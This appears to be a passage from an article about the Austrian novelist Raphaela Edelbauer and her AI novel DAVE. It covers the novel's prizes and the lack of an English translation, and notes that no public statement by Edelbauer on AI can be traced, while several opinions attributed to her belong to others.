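In November 2019 Edelbauer was one of three nominees for the debut prize at the Austrian Book Prize. According to Kadletz, the guests were thirsty and there were no waiters, so she went behind the bar and began serving drinks. Two years later *DAVE* won the main prize. The culture ministry, the booksellers' association (Hauptverband des Österreichischen Buchhandels) and the Vienna Chamber of Labour run the competition. In 2024 the winner received 20,000 euros and the four other finalists 2,500 each (Hauptverband des Österreichischen Buchhandels, 2024).

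DAVE was also nominated for best German-language novel at two German science fiction awards, the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis and the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, according to the database Author Wars.

A more surprising honour followed on 13 November 2025, when the GDD (2025), a German association for data protection and data security, gave Edelbauer its annual award. Most earlier winners were politicians, data protection officials or journalists, although the novelist Marc Elsberg received it in 2020. The association singled out *DAVE* as a contribution to the debate on data protection, digital ethics and power. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, the previous year's winner, gave the speech in Edelbauer's honour and recommended her "iterative, exploratory approach to AI" as a guide for everyone. The choice makes sense given the novel's copying sessions, in which an employee hands over his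 memories in return for a pay rise and his employer can go on using them without him.

Readers who know only English still cannot read the novel. New Books in German recommended it in spring 2021 but lists no English edition. The guide lists publishers in Italy, France, Britain and Australia as buyers of *The Liquid Land*, but no foreign buyer for *DAVE*. Its five-year guarantee of help with translating the novel has also expired, so an English-language publisher would have to ask the Austrian culture ministry whether it could still support a translation.

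## What Edelbauer has said about AI, the technology industry and writing

There is no traceable interview, speech or essay in which Edelbauer says in her own name whether a machine could be conscious, what she thinks of the technology industry, how she researched *DAVE*, or what language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, mean for literature and authors. She may well have discussed these subjects, since prize-winning novelists give many interviews. The most likely places to find her comments are the archives of Austrian newspapers and broadcasters, and any recording of the 2021 Austrian Book Prize ceremony. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether her views changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

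Several opinions that could pass for Edelbauer's belong to other people. The one most easily mistaken for hers is in ZKM's *Raphaela Edelbauer reads »DAVE«* (2021), an arts centre's announcement of a reading in Karlsruhe on 11 July that year, which never took place. It presents *DAVE* as a book about a "fallacy", the view that progress in the form of an intelligent machine can eliminate every human problem. This is a reasonable description of the laboratory's creed, but the description is the arts centre's. The announcement also includes the questions of what purpose Dave really serves and who will benefit from him. btb used almost the same words to describe the paperback two years later, so the wording probably comes from the publisher's publicity.

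Barbara Kadletz's portrait of Edelbauer in Buchkultur is headlined "Hirn in die Cloud, jetzt!" ("Brain into the cloud, now!"). The headline is in quotation marks next to Edelbauer's name, so a casual reader could take it for her demand. Kadletz does not say whose words they are, though they would suit the novel's Transhumanists, and she quotes nothing from Edelbauer about AI.

The GDD's announcement of the November 2025 data protection award quotes only Katharina Zweig's speech, not Edelbauer. According to the association, Zweig considers Edelbauer's kind of reflection essential because of the enormous amounts of data, the complex neural networks and the resulting concentration of power. Edelbauer may share this view, but her acceptance of the prize doesn't show that she does.

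Her research is a little easier to judge, because some of it is visible in the book. Kadletz credits her with enormous background knowledge. Brandstetter finds reflections from mathematics, philosophy, theology and physics in the novel, and scholarly articles on memory techniques inserted at three points. Edelbauer evidently read widely, but it is impossible to tell from the novel whether she also interviewed programmers, visited a laboratory or wrote code herself.

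Two indirect reports come closest to a statement by Edelbauer on writing, but neither addresses what machines can do or whether they compete with authors. Plieseis says that Edelbauer left the novel's form open on purpose. Kadletz mentions a text she wrote for the anthology *Und wie wir hassen* ("And how we hate"), in which she rejected the label "Fräuleinwunder" (girl wonder), which German critics had used for young women writers since the late 1990s.

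The novel also doesn't show what she thinks of language models, because it came out almost two years before ChatGPT. The laboratory's method looks dated in late 2026. Its programmers write scripts, whereas a language model learns from large amounts of text, and nobody has to program it to order in a restaurant. Current models also rarely make the kind of mistake that put Dave's dinner guest in the pot.

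The AI industry is also discussing the question of machine consciousness that *DAVE* raises. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, the AI company Anthropic employs a researcher who examines its systems for signs of consciousness and is meant to look after their well-being. In the same article, the computer scientist Karsten Wendland warns against basing decisions about AI on illusions. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious.
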